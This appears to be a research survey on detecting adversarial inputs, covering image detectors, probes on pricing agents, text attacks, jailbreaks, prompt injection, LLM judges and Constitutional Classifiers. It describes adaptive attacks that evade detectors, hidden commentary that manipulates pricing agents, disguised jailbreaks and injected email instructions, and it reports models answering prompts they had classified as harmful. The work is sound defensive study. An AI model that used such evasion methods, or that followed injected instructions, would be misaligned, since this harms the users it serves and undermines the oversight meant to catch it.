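If two pictures both depend on the part of the network that recognises wings, small changes to that part should affect the loss on both. An input that gets its label in some other way should not vary with the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a network and that a trigger in the input switches on. They also tried it on four adversarial attacks against an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

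| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks | 0.972 |
| Square, which uses only the network's outputs | 0.888 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.880 |

These were static tests, and Keenan and colleagues give no perturbation budget or false-positive rate for them. Many different ROC curves have an AUROC of 0.880. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would catch about half of the one-step attacks and about 91% of the PGD attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images.

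The figures also come from the offline version of the detector, which needs all the test inputs at once. It arranges them on a map by how strongly their loss records correlate and scores each by its distance from the ten nearest trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues note that the offline version probably does better when several anomalous inputs resemble one another. A service that receives one attack among thousands of clean images would not have that advantage. Checking an image takes about 0.12 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, though using fewer steps would make it much faster.

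The theory behind the method also fits backdoors better than adversarial examples. A backdoor has to leave the network's ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend on parameters that matter little for clean inputs. Nobody trains a separate mechanism into the network for an adversarial example. If an attack gives an image of a dog the fragile patterns found in natural images of cats, the network should process it much as it processes those images, and its loss should vary with theirs. The high score for PGD suggests that standard attacks do not imitate clean inputs this well, but an adaptive attacker could try to, by taking noisy steps of the same kind and searching for a perturbation whose loss record follows that of clean images in the target class.

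### Counting active features

None of these detectors uses superposition directly, but the account suggests that an attacked image should activate unusually many of the network's internal features. In the example with 80 overlapping features, the attack activates many features slightly, while a natural image activates only a few.

Gorton and Lewis counted them with sparse autoencoders in ResNet18, using 100,000 images per group. The last two columns of this table are estimates, calculated from their standard errors on the assumption that the counts are roughly normally distributed:

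| Stage of the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | AUROC of the count, one-step | AUROC of the count, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 0.53 | above 0.99 |

The sign exists, and a simple count might detect PGD very well, but the best stage for detection depends on the attack. At the last stage, the count nearly triples under PGD but is almost useless for detecting the one-step attack, which stands out most at the first stage.

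Gorton and Lewis measured the count to support their explanation of adversarial examples, and they did not build a detector from it or attack one. They did not include images with random noise in their comparison, so it does not show whether the count distinguishes attacks from other disturbances of the pixels. Stevinson and colleagues did include noisy images when they compared active features in a larger network, but they describe that work as preliminary and did not build a detector either.

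An adaptive attacker could also try to keep the number of active features low. In the example, raising just seven of the 80 features by 1 each adds 0.35, which is enough to pass the threshold. The attacker would need a budget large enough to switch those seven features fully on, and a person might then notice them in the picture.

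## Inputs that form a separate cluster inside the network

The sixth definition uses the whole hidden representation rather than only the number of active features. Under this definition, an input is adversarial if its representation lies in a region separate from the representations of clean inputs. If φ(x) is the representation of x at some layer, there must be a region A that contains φ(x′) for adversarial inputs x′ and excludes φ(x) for nearly all clean inputs x. The detector rejects any input whose representation falls in A.

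A researcher can detect attacks without knowing why they form a separate cluster. The attacks may lie off the data manifold or exploit overlapping features, but the researcher only needs to find the boundary between them and normal inputs, usually by training a classifier on examples of both.

A static test can support the claim that some boundary separates the attacks in its test set from clean data, but not that every successful attack falls beyond that boundary, because the test's attacks all come from fixed procedures. A single successful attack on the clean side refutes the broader claim. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, an attack of the right size gives attacked inputs the same distribution as clean ones, so no boundary can separate them.

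### Distance in units of a class's spread

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the hidden representations of each class as a normal distribution. From the training data they compute the average representation μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much representations vary in each direction. The suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

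min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, and a class is centred at (0,0) with a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. The point (3,0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0,1.5) scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is only half as far from the centre, but it is more suspicious because clean images of this class rarely vary that much in the second number. If the class is normally distributed, about 32% of its clean images score above 2.25 and about 1% score above 9.

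A threshold of 6 would reject about 5% of these clean images. If every attack in a static test landed near (0,1.5), the detector would catch them all. An attack that produced the same wrong label but ended at (3,0) would get through, and the static test would not rule out such an attack.

The full detector computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. Before scoring, it shifts the input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which separated clean from abnormal images better in the experiments. Lee and colleagues chose the weights by training on clean images and examples of an attack, so the detector depends partly on which attack they used.

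They assumed normal distributions because normal classes with a shared covariance would give class probabilities of the same form as a standard classifier's output. Other distributions can give that form too, so the match does not show that the classes are normal. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. That is evidence that the classes are well separated, but the false-positive rate depends on the outer edges of each class, where the distribution may not be normal.

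### Counting the dimensions around an input

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Around a point on a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it quadruples them, and in m dimensions it multiplies them by 2^m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate m from the distances r₁ to r_k between an input's representation and its k nearest neighbours:

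LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹, summed over i from 1 to k.

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. A high value means the neighbours are all at roughly the same distance, with few close by.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because perturbations usually push images off the data manifold, into a space with far more dimensions. They also expect an adversarial input's neighbours to come from more than one manifold of clean images. LID can distinguish points that density can't. In one of their examples, two points have the same density score and the same average distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

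Their detector estimates LID at every layer, using a random batch of 100 clean training images and 20 or 30 neighbours. A simple classifier then combines the estimates. Like Feinman and colleagues, they counted images with random noise as clean. In static tests against an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the AUROC was 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. The lowest AUROC, 0.82, was for the one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10.

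The argument for high LID values is strongest near a boundary between classes, where an input has neighbours from several classes. If an attack continues until the input's representation is surrounded by those of images from the wrong class, its neighbours may all come from one surface, and its LID may look ordinary. *GradID* (2025) applies LID to a network's gradients instead of its representations.

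### Attacks missing from the training data

Lee and colleagues compared the two scores on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They first trained each detector on the attack used in the test, then on one-step gradient attacks alone:

| Detector and training attack | One-step gradient | Iterated gradient | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, same attack | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
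| Mahalanobis, same attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| LID, one-step only | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis, one-step only | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The entries are AUROCs. Mahalanobis distance did better throughout, and it lost little on unseen attacks except DeepFool, which searches for the nearest boundary between labels. The paper's introduction gives nearly the same two figures for the Carlini and Wagner attack, 82.9% and 95.8%, but describes them as the shares of attacks caught while 95% of clean images are accepted. That would be a much stronger result, since an AUROC of 0.958 would mean catching about 79% of attacks at that setting if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

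Later tests were less favourable. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Although they trained each LID detector on the same attack and setting used to test it, the share of Carlini and Wagner attacks caught on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at the lowest setting to 40% at the highest.

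Detectors trained on all five settings together did worse, catching less than 45% of attacks at every setting. If adversarial inputs shared one region, more varied examples should have helped to outline it. The classifier that combines the LID estimates may be partly responsible, because it can only draw a flat boundary.

Lu and colleagues also attacked a different network and tested the resulting images on the protected one. On MNIST, the most effective of these attacks reduced the protected model's accuracy to under 2%. The detector caught about 31% of the images, and about 68% of all the images both fooled the model and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the weakest transferred attacks, but the model still classified 96% of those images correctly, so few of the missed images had fooled it.

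Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* that how well a detector works also depends on the network. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on a ResNet but only 0.62 on ShuffleNet, a smaller network. When they trained the Mahalanobis and LID detectors on iterated gradient attacks made on ShuffleNet and tested them on Carlini and Wagner attacks made on the ResNet, both scored 0.50.

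Evidence is mixed on how well LID transfers to unseen attacks. Ma and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector on one-step attacks and reported an AUROC of 0.93 against the unseen Carlini and Wagner attack. In a very similar experiment, *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports an LID score of 66 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 29 on MNIST.

### Attackers who know about the detector

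Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to lower the LID as well as change the label. It failed on at least 95.7% of images in each dataset. But Lu and colleagues note that other researchers had already bypassed the same detector with high-confidence attacks, and a survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues lists it as circumventable. In adaptive tests by Mao and colleagues, up to 72% of attacks got past LID and up to 80% got past Mahalanobis distance.

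*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the model's original answer, even after the picture has become hard for people to recognise. These images are more like the altered digits whose true class changes while the prediction stays the same than like the panda. With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images, detectors based on the model's confidence caught none of the attack images, and a Mahalanobis detector caught all of them. An adaptive attacker evaded the Mahalanobis detector with no loss of success, so the attack could succeed without crossing the boundary that had separated the static attacks from clean images.

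*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns medical images, describes Mahalanobis distance as good at detecting typical attacks but still vulnerable to adaptive ones.

### Linear probes and pricing agents

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden representations. It estimates the probability that an input is adversarial as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · φ(x) + b))),

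where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Inputs with equal probability lie on a flat surface, so the probe works well if a flat boundary separates the two groups. Unlike the Mahalanobis score for a single layer, it needs examples of attacks.

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested probes on language models that set prices in a simulated market. In each round, a model reads recent prices and profits and chooses its firm's next price. The attacker is a rival firm that can change how this information is presented but cannot give the model instructions. It can write the prices as words, list the firms in a different order, or add commentary about "stagnating" conditions and weakening demand. Demand is fixed and the model has been told the demand parameters, so the commentary adds no information about demand.

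The commentary still had large effects. On the profit index, 0 is the level expected from ordinary competition and 1 is the level if the firms jointly maximised profit. In a market with two firms, the "stagnating" sentence lowered the index for the model Gemma-9B from −0.15 to −3.84.

For the probes, Lee and Park ran four models through 20 separate episodes under each condition. They recorded the representation of the last input token, just before the model began its answer, in five rounds of every episode. This gave 100 representations per model and condition. They trained on 16 groups of episodes and tested on the other four, rotating the groups, and chose the layer using only training data. One of the twelve combinations of model and attack could not be re-evaluated because its data were unavailable. The results for the other eleven were:

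| Attack | Models | Cosine distance between average representations | Linear probe AUROC | Size of change in profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stagnating" commentary | 4 | 0.033 to 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.72 to 3.69 |
| "Stabilizing" commentary | 4 | 0.014 to 0.046 | 1.000 | 0.30 to 1.12 |
| Prices written as words | 3 | 0.002 to 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.16 to 2.04 |

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two representations and is 0 when they point the same way. Two groups can be perfectly separable even when the cosine distance between their averages is tiny. Suppose the average clean representation is (10,0) and the average attacked one is (10,1). The cosine distance between them is 0.005. But if the second number has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, the averages are ten standard deviations apart, and a probe using only that number can separate the groups almost perfectly.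 For the same reason, (0,1.5) was more suspicious than (3,0).

Lee and Park warn against reading too much into the perfect scores. The probes were tested only on the kinds of attack used to train them, so the results do not show that the probes would detect other kinds. The results also do not identify what causes the model to change its price. Detecting that someone has changed the input neither shows that the resulting price is harmful nor prevents it. The probe scored 1.000 whether the index moved by 3.69 or by only 0.16.

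The scores also have a simpler explanation. Both kinds of commentary appear on a line labelled "Market signal:", which the baseline prompts lack, so a text search for that label would also score 1.000. Prices written as words are just as easy to detect without looking inside the model. The attacks also changed the prices firms charged, which appear in later prompts, so a probe might be detecting the market's history as well as the altered text.

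The sample was also small for estimating the false-positive rate. Even with no errors on 100 independent clean inputs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The uncertainty here is larger because each episode supplied five of the 100 representations, so they were not independent.

### Response profiles in vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP represents images and texts in the same space. It can classify a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a cat", is closest to it. An attack on the picture changes which caption is closest, and may also change how the picture compares with many unrelated texts.

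Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector from this wider pattern in October 2026:

1. Measure the picture's similarity to 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.
2. Summarise the similarities in each category, and check whether prompts with related meanings give similar results.
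3. Compute a squared Mahalanobis distance from clean responses for each of the two strongest categories.
4. Shift, blur or otherwise slightly change the picture, and measure how much its representation and similarities move.
5. Feed the resulting 43 numbers to a small network trained on clean and attacked pictures.

The tests covered five attacks on three versions of CLIP, using CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUROC on the other four attacks was still between 0.901 and 0.998. It transferred much better than LID and Mahalanobis distance did in some of the earlier tests, although those used different networks and attacks.

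The scores fell when attackers took the detector into account. These AUROCs are averages over PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and an attack that bends the image instead of changing its pixel values directly:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
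| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The response profile was the best of the five, but its AUROC was only 0.793. If the scores for clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 31% of attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images.

Much of the detector's success comes from the fourth step. In a static PGD test on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate using only the category summaries. Adding the small changes to the picture raised this to 88%, and the full set of features reached 93%. The detector therefore relies partly on where a single representation lies and partly on fragility, which detectors that add noise or simplify the image also use. The extra views raise the processing time from about 13 to 29 milliseconds per picture.

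Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler detector that uses only the probability of the model's chosen caption. In static tests on Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the response profile in six of the 15 combinations of attack and model. But it was far less consistent, with an AUROC as low as 0.58 on STL-10.

### Moving a detector to another network

A boundary in one network's representation space cannot simply be reused in another's. Two networks may give the same labels but represent the same picture with different values, or even in a different number of dimensions. An operator who upgrades a classifier may therefore have to replace its detector too.

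*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) reuses part of the old detector. The detector takes representations from four stages of a network and converts each into a list of 128 numbers. It then compares the four lists, combines them according to how similar they are, and produces a suspicion score. For a new network, *GraphRectify* keeps the parts that compare and combine the lists but retrains the parts that produce them. A small correction step also adjusts each list, using the old network's representation of the same image as a guide.

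They tested moves between two sizes of ResNet in both directions, and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a different design. The tests covered CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, with between 1% and 100% of the new network's training data available. All four attacks tried to fool the classifier and the detector together, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector on the new network | AUROC |
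|---|---|
| Old detector reused without training | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector adapted, without the correction step | 0.819 |
| Old detector adapted, with corrections but no guidance from the old network | 0.819 |
| Full GraphRectify | 0.877 |

The attacks lowered the suspicion score, so even a detector that had learned nothing useful could end up below 0.5. The 0.299 therefore does not necessarily mean that the old detector's scores reverse on a new network by themselves. In the move to MobileNetV2, some of the untrained detector's connecting layers also had random weights because the old ones did not fit.

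With 1% of the data, training from scratch did better than the full GraphRectify method, at 0.789 compared with 0.764. With 5% or more, GraphRectify did better on average, though on STL-10 it needed at least 25%. Its largest gains were on SVHN, where it averaged 0.938 compared with 0.819 for training from scratch.

These gains require the operator to keep running the old network alongside the new one. Without the old network's guidance, the adapted detector did worse than one trained from scratch, so the gains may come more from using a second network than from transferring the old boundary. The guidance may also have weakened the attacks. The method treats the old network's representations as constants when it computes gradients. If the attacks used the same computation, their gradients would have missed how changes to the image affected the score through the old network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far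 do not distinguish between these possibilities, and they list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

### What the boundary separates

A detector with a high AUROC has learned some difference between two sets of inputs. The difference may be the attack's effect on the model, a trace of the method used to make the attack, or an ordinary change of topic or style that happens to come with the attack.

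A detector that learns the traces of one attack method can score adversarial examples from another as less suspicious than ordinary inputs. Ma and colleagues trained a dropout-uncertainty detector on one-step gradient attacks, then tested it on an iterated attack that continues well past the decision boundary. Its AUROC was 0.03, where 0.5 is chance, which fits the earlier finding by Feinman and colleagues that such attacks rarely raise uncertainty.

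When text inputs form a separate cluster, their topic may be the reason. A probe trained on jailbreaks and harmless questions may learn to recognise dangerous subjects, because the jailbreaks ask for something dangerous. It would then also reject a plain dangerous request that the model was already going to refuse. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) guards against this by fitting a Mahalanobis score to legitimate prompts on both harmless and harmful subjects. The score then measures distance from both groups, and the paper reports that it works well across different types of jailbreak. An unusual writing style could still raise the score, whether or not the prompt gets past the model's refusals.

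The pricing study could distinguish between these explanations with a few more groups of test inputs:

| Input | What a rejection would suggest |
|---|---|
| Accurate commentary from an honest supplier | The probe detects commentary |
| Prices that an honest supplier writes as words | The probe detects formatting |
| An attack sentence that leaves the model's price unchanged | The probe detects the sentence, not its effect |
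| A new attack with different wording and layout | The probe detects something that several attacks share |

Lee and Park recommend testing on informative updates and unseen attacks. They had already written neutral sentences under the same "Market signal:" label to check whether added text alone changed the models' prices, but their probe experiments compared the attacks only with the plain baseline. Running the probes on the neutral sentences would be an easy first check.

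A probe that detects only commentary could be useful to an operator who never expects any, but that operator could instead delete the commentary before the model reads it. When Lee and Park did this for Gemma-9B, the profit index under the "stagnating" attack rose from −3.84 to 0.36 without any detector. However, deletion also removes honest commentary, which may be worth reading in a market where demand really changes.

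## Language models: attacks with no clean original

Any change to a text is visible, even a change of one character. Attacks on text classifiers still start from a clean original, but researchers have had to replace "too small to notice" with some other kind of similarity. Attacks on chatbots and other general language models often have no clean original.

### Similar spelling and similar meaning

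TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for attacking text classifiers, sorts attacks on natural language processing (NLP) models by whether the altered text is similar to the original in spelling or in meaning. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The film was great" as positive. Under the spelling definition, "The film was graet" is adversarial if the classifier labels it negative, because it looks almost the same as the original. A paraphrase such as "The movie was terrific" is adversarial under the meaning definition if the classifier labels it negative.

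Spelling is easier to measure. Edit distance counts the characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It obeys the triangle inequality, so Tramèr's construction of a slow robust classifier from a detector works for it too. But a small edit can change the true label, as when changing one letter turns "The plot is not dull" into "The plot is now dull".

Similarity of meaning is closer to what matters, but nobody has an exact measure of it. Attacks usually use another language model to check that the altered text is grammatical and keeps the same meaning. If that model makes a mistake, the text's true label may change.

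In one of TextAttack's examples, a spelling attack ran on 200 short film reviews. It skipped the 43 that the classifier had already mislabelled and succeeded on 128 of the other 157 (81.5%), reducing the classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 14.5%. The attack changed an average of 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a 19-word review. According to the guide, a spellchecker may undo many such changes.

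Both definitions cover only changes to a clean text, and not inputs that someone writes from scratch to fool a model.

### Finding the replaced words

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for attacks that replace words with similar ones. The paper defines x′ as adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x) (the prediction-change comparison) and x′ stays close to x in meaning.

Their detector uses ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words that another model had swapped into ordinary sentences. An attacker who swaps words should leave similar traces. The detector works as follows:

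1. Run ELECTRA on the text to estimate, for each word or piece of a word, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. Blank out the five pieces with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the classifier on the text before and after blanking.
4. Square the change in the classifier's confidence in its original label. Reject the text if the result is above 0.09, which means that the confidence moved by more than 0.3.

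In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier labelled the original as science and technology with a confidence of 0.97 and the altered text as world news with a confidence of 0.54. After blanking, it again chose science and technology, with a confidence of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the score was at least 0.25.

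The tests used news articles, film reviews and restaurant reviews, with four word-replacement attacks on each:

| Detector | AUROC in the 12 tests | Time for 2,444 news texts |
|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 0.965 to 0.989 | 35 seconds |
| Deleting each word in turn | 0.953 to 0.975 | 384 seconds |
| Perplexity | 0.627 to 0.886 | 123 seconds |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It did poorly as a suspicion score, especially against an attack designed to keep the text fluent and grammatical, where its AUROC was at most 0.69. RTD-Guard did about as well against that attack as against the others, so it was not just detecting clumsy phrases such as "hoax battalion leiter". But that phrase hardly preserves the meaning of the original, and it is doubtful that a text containing it meets Zhu and colleagues' own definition.

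The choice of words to blank matters more than what replaces them. Deleting the suspicious words, or filling the gaps with likely ones, worked nearly as well as blanking. Another method, which blanks the words that most influence the label, did worse as it blanked more words, because in a clean review those are often the words that express the opinion. The words ELECTRA scores as most suspicious in clean text tend to be names and rare terms, which the classifier usually doesn't need.

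RTD-Guard caught at least 96.3% of the attacks in every test while rejecting 10% of clean texts. Zhu and colleagues give no detection rate at a lower false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms at that setting would be false. All the tests were static, but ELECTRA is public, so an adaptive attacker could run it too and keep only the replacements it classifies as original. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

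### Why jailbreaks and prompt injections do not fit

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker can write one from scratch, in which case there is no clean input x and the comparisons h(x′) ≠ h(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x) are undefined. The error-region comparison, h(x′) ≠ c(x′), needs only the attacker's input, but it assumes a single correct answer, and a prompt can have many acceptable ones.

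Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older ones. Their team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who tested many of the image detectors.

Image attacks needed a limit on distance because the correct label depends on the picture. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not caused an error when the classifier answers "dog", and the limit excludes such replacements. Jailbreak tests need no such limit because the rule being tested applies to every prompt. For example, a model should not give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the prompt. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model.

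But a definition with no limits also covers trivial cases. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but gives the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues find no agreed standard for which prompts should count as attacks.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be the easier problem, since a developer only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to show that a model never gives the forbidden information.

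A prompt injection consists of instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. The success of a prompt injection can be easier to define. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email and the model messages a stranger instead, a researcher can find that action in the log.

However, the attacker can again write any text, and it need not contain anything objectionable. "Forward this to Anna" is an ordinary request if the user writes it and an attack if the sender of the email does. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a detector needs information about who wrote it or what the user wanted.

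### Judges in place of a definition

"Harmful" has no formal definition either. In early jailbreak studies, researchers searched the model's response for certain phrases. They now usually use a second language model, called a judge, to classify the response as harmful or not.

Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score well merely by resembling the judge. If an attack produces 100 harmful responses and the judge labels 80 of them harmful, a defence that filters outputs with a similar model blocks those 80. The judge labels none of the other 20 harmful, so the attack's reported success rate is 0%, although 20 harmful responses got through.

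*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They collected human ratings of 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups, but it also reports fewer responses at higher harm ratings, which is consistent with 22% being the harmful share.) On a balanced set of 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

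This test was harder than ordinary use. Every response had already misled or convinced one judge, so the set contained few plain refusals, which any judge would get right. The human ratings also depend on the definition of harmful, which here covered any response in which the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A stricter definition would have put the share of harmful responses below 22%.

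Judges are particularly unreliable against attacks that try many prompts. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 small random variations of a request and keeps the response the judge rates as most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about ten out of 10,000 harmless responses as successful attacks.

Such mistakes also distort detectors' scores. If the judge counts a harmless response as a successful attack, the evaluation wrongly records a false negative for a detector that accepted the prompt. If the judge misses a harmful response, the evaluation leaves out a real false negative.

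### The case for simpler objectives

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for avoiding the judge by studying attacks whose success anyone can check. They suggest, for example, testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to recognise than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers then know that a successful prompt exists, and they can check for success by searching the output for the key.

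Schwinn and colleagues also want separate tests for separate kinds of harm. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to refuse to do so. A low overall score may then reflect the developer's choices as much as the model's weakness under attack.

Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to their proposal, which is that progress on simple tests may not carry over to real systems. People have found that simple rewordings of a request get past many models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A model that never reveals its key might still answer a reworded request for something dangerous. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer the simpler tests as a complement to realistic ones. Rando and colleagues similarly recommend formal, well-defined problems for scientific understanding, but accept that demonstrations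 of attacks on real systems are useful when the potential harm is clear.

The simple tests would show which attacks succeeded, so they would give a detector's exact false-negative rate. But the rate for attacks that steal keys may not be close to the rate for attacks that elicit harmful advice.

Language offers detectors one advantage over images. A language model returns text instead of a single label, so a second model can read it and assess its content.

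### Three things a detector can look for

A detector for a language model can look for signs of how someone made the prompt, for a change in the model's behaviour, or for content that a written policy forbids. A perplexity filter, for example, does the first by rejecting improbable text. To detect a change in behaviour, an operator could reword the prompt and reject it if the model answers one version and refuses the other. A policy detector is typically another language model that reads the prompt, the response or both.

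Consider three requests. One asks what to do about a snake bite. Another asks openly how to track someone's location in secret, which the policy forbids and the model refuses. The last is the same question about tracking with its letters in reverse order, and this time the model answers. The verdicts would be:

| Request | Origin of the prompt | Change in behaviour | Forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
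| Snake bite | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Secret tracking, asked openly | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Secret tracking, spelled backwards | Reject | Reject | Reject, if the detector can read it |

The open request contains no trick and does not change the model's usual behaviour, so only the policy detector rejects it. The other two detectors accept it, which does no damage as long as the model refuses to answer. If the model answers, they miss a harmful response, because there is still no odd text and no change between the two versions.

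Models sometimes answer prompts that they classify as harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked models to classify prompts as harmful or benign and, separately, to respond to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

The verdicts on the disguised request depend on the disguise. If the attacker wraps the question in fluent fiction, a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject it. But the filter would reject a harmless question about snake bites if its letters were reversed. As with failed attacks on image classifiers, whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on the detector's purpose.

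Mariaccia and colleagues tested detectors on both plain and disguised requests in early 2025. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are products that focus on jailbreaks. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general models, which the researchers simply asked whether each prompt was harmful or benign:

| Detector | Disguised harmful requests caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
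| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |

(The headings in the paper suggest the opposite order for the two detection rates, but its results by type of harm show that the very low figures belong to the plain requests.)

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed nearly all the plain requests, which they were not designed to catch, since they look for signs of an attack. They also failed on simple encodings such as base64, which suggests that they recognised particular known disguises rather than disguise in general. GPT-4's figures may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers used it to help label the prompts.

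The general models had no written policy to apply, and this affected some categories much more than others. Six of them caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only between 3% and 30% of requests for expert advice that the researchers considered harmful. The low rates may partly reflect disagreement about what a chatbot should refuse, which a better detector would not resolve.

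A prompt injection such as "Forward this to Anna" is fluent and contains nothing forbidden, so a perplexity filter and a content policy would both accept it. A behaviour detector could catch it by comparing the model's actions with the task the user set.

### A deployed policy classifier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses detectors based on a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version. The policy, called a "constitution", lists rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. One example in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain chemical weapons. A language model writes training examples from these rules, and the classifiers learn from the examples.

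According to Anthropic, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. The first version judged prompts and responses separately, and attackers found ways to make a response look harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt. The new system considers the two together:

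1. A linear probe, like those that detected altered prices in the pricing experiment, reads Claude's hidden representations while the model writes its response.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model trained on the policy examines the prompt and the response so far. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

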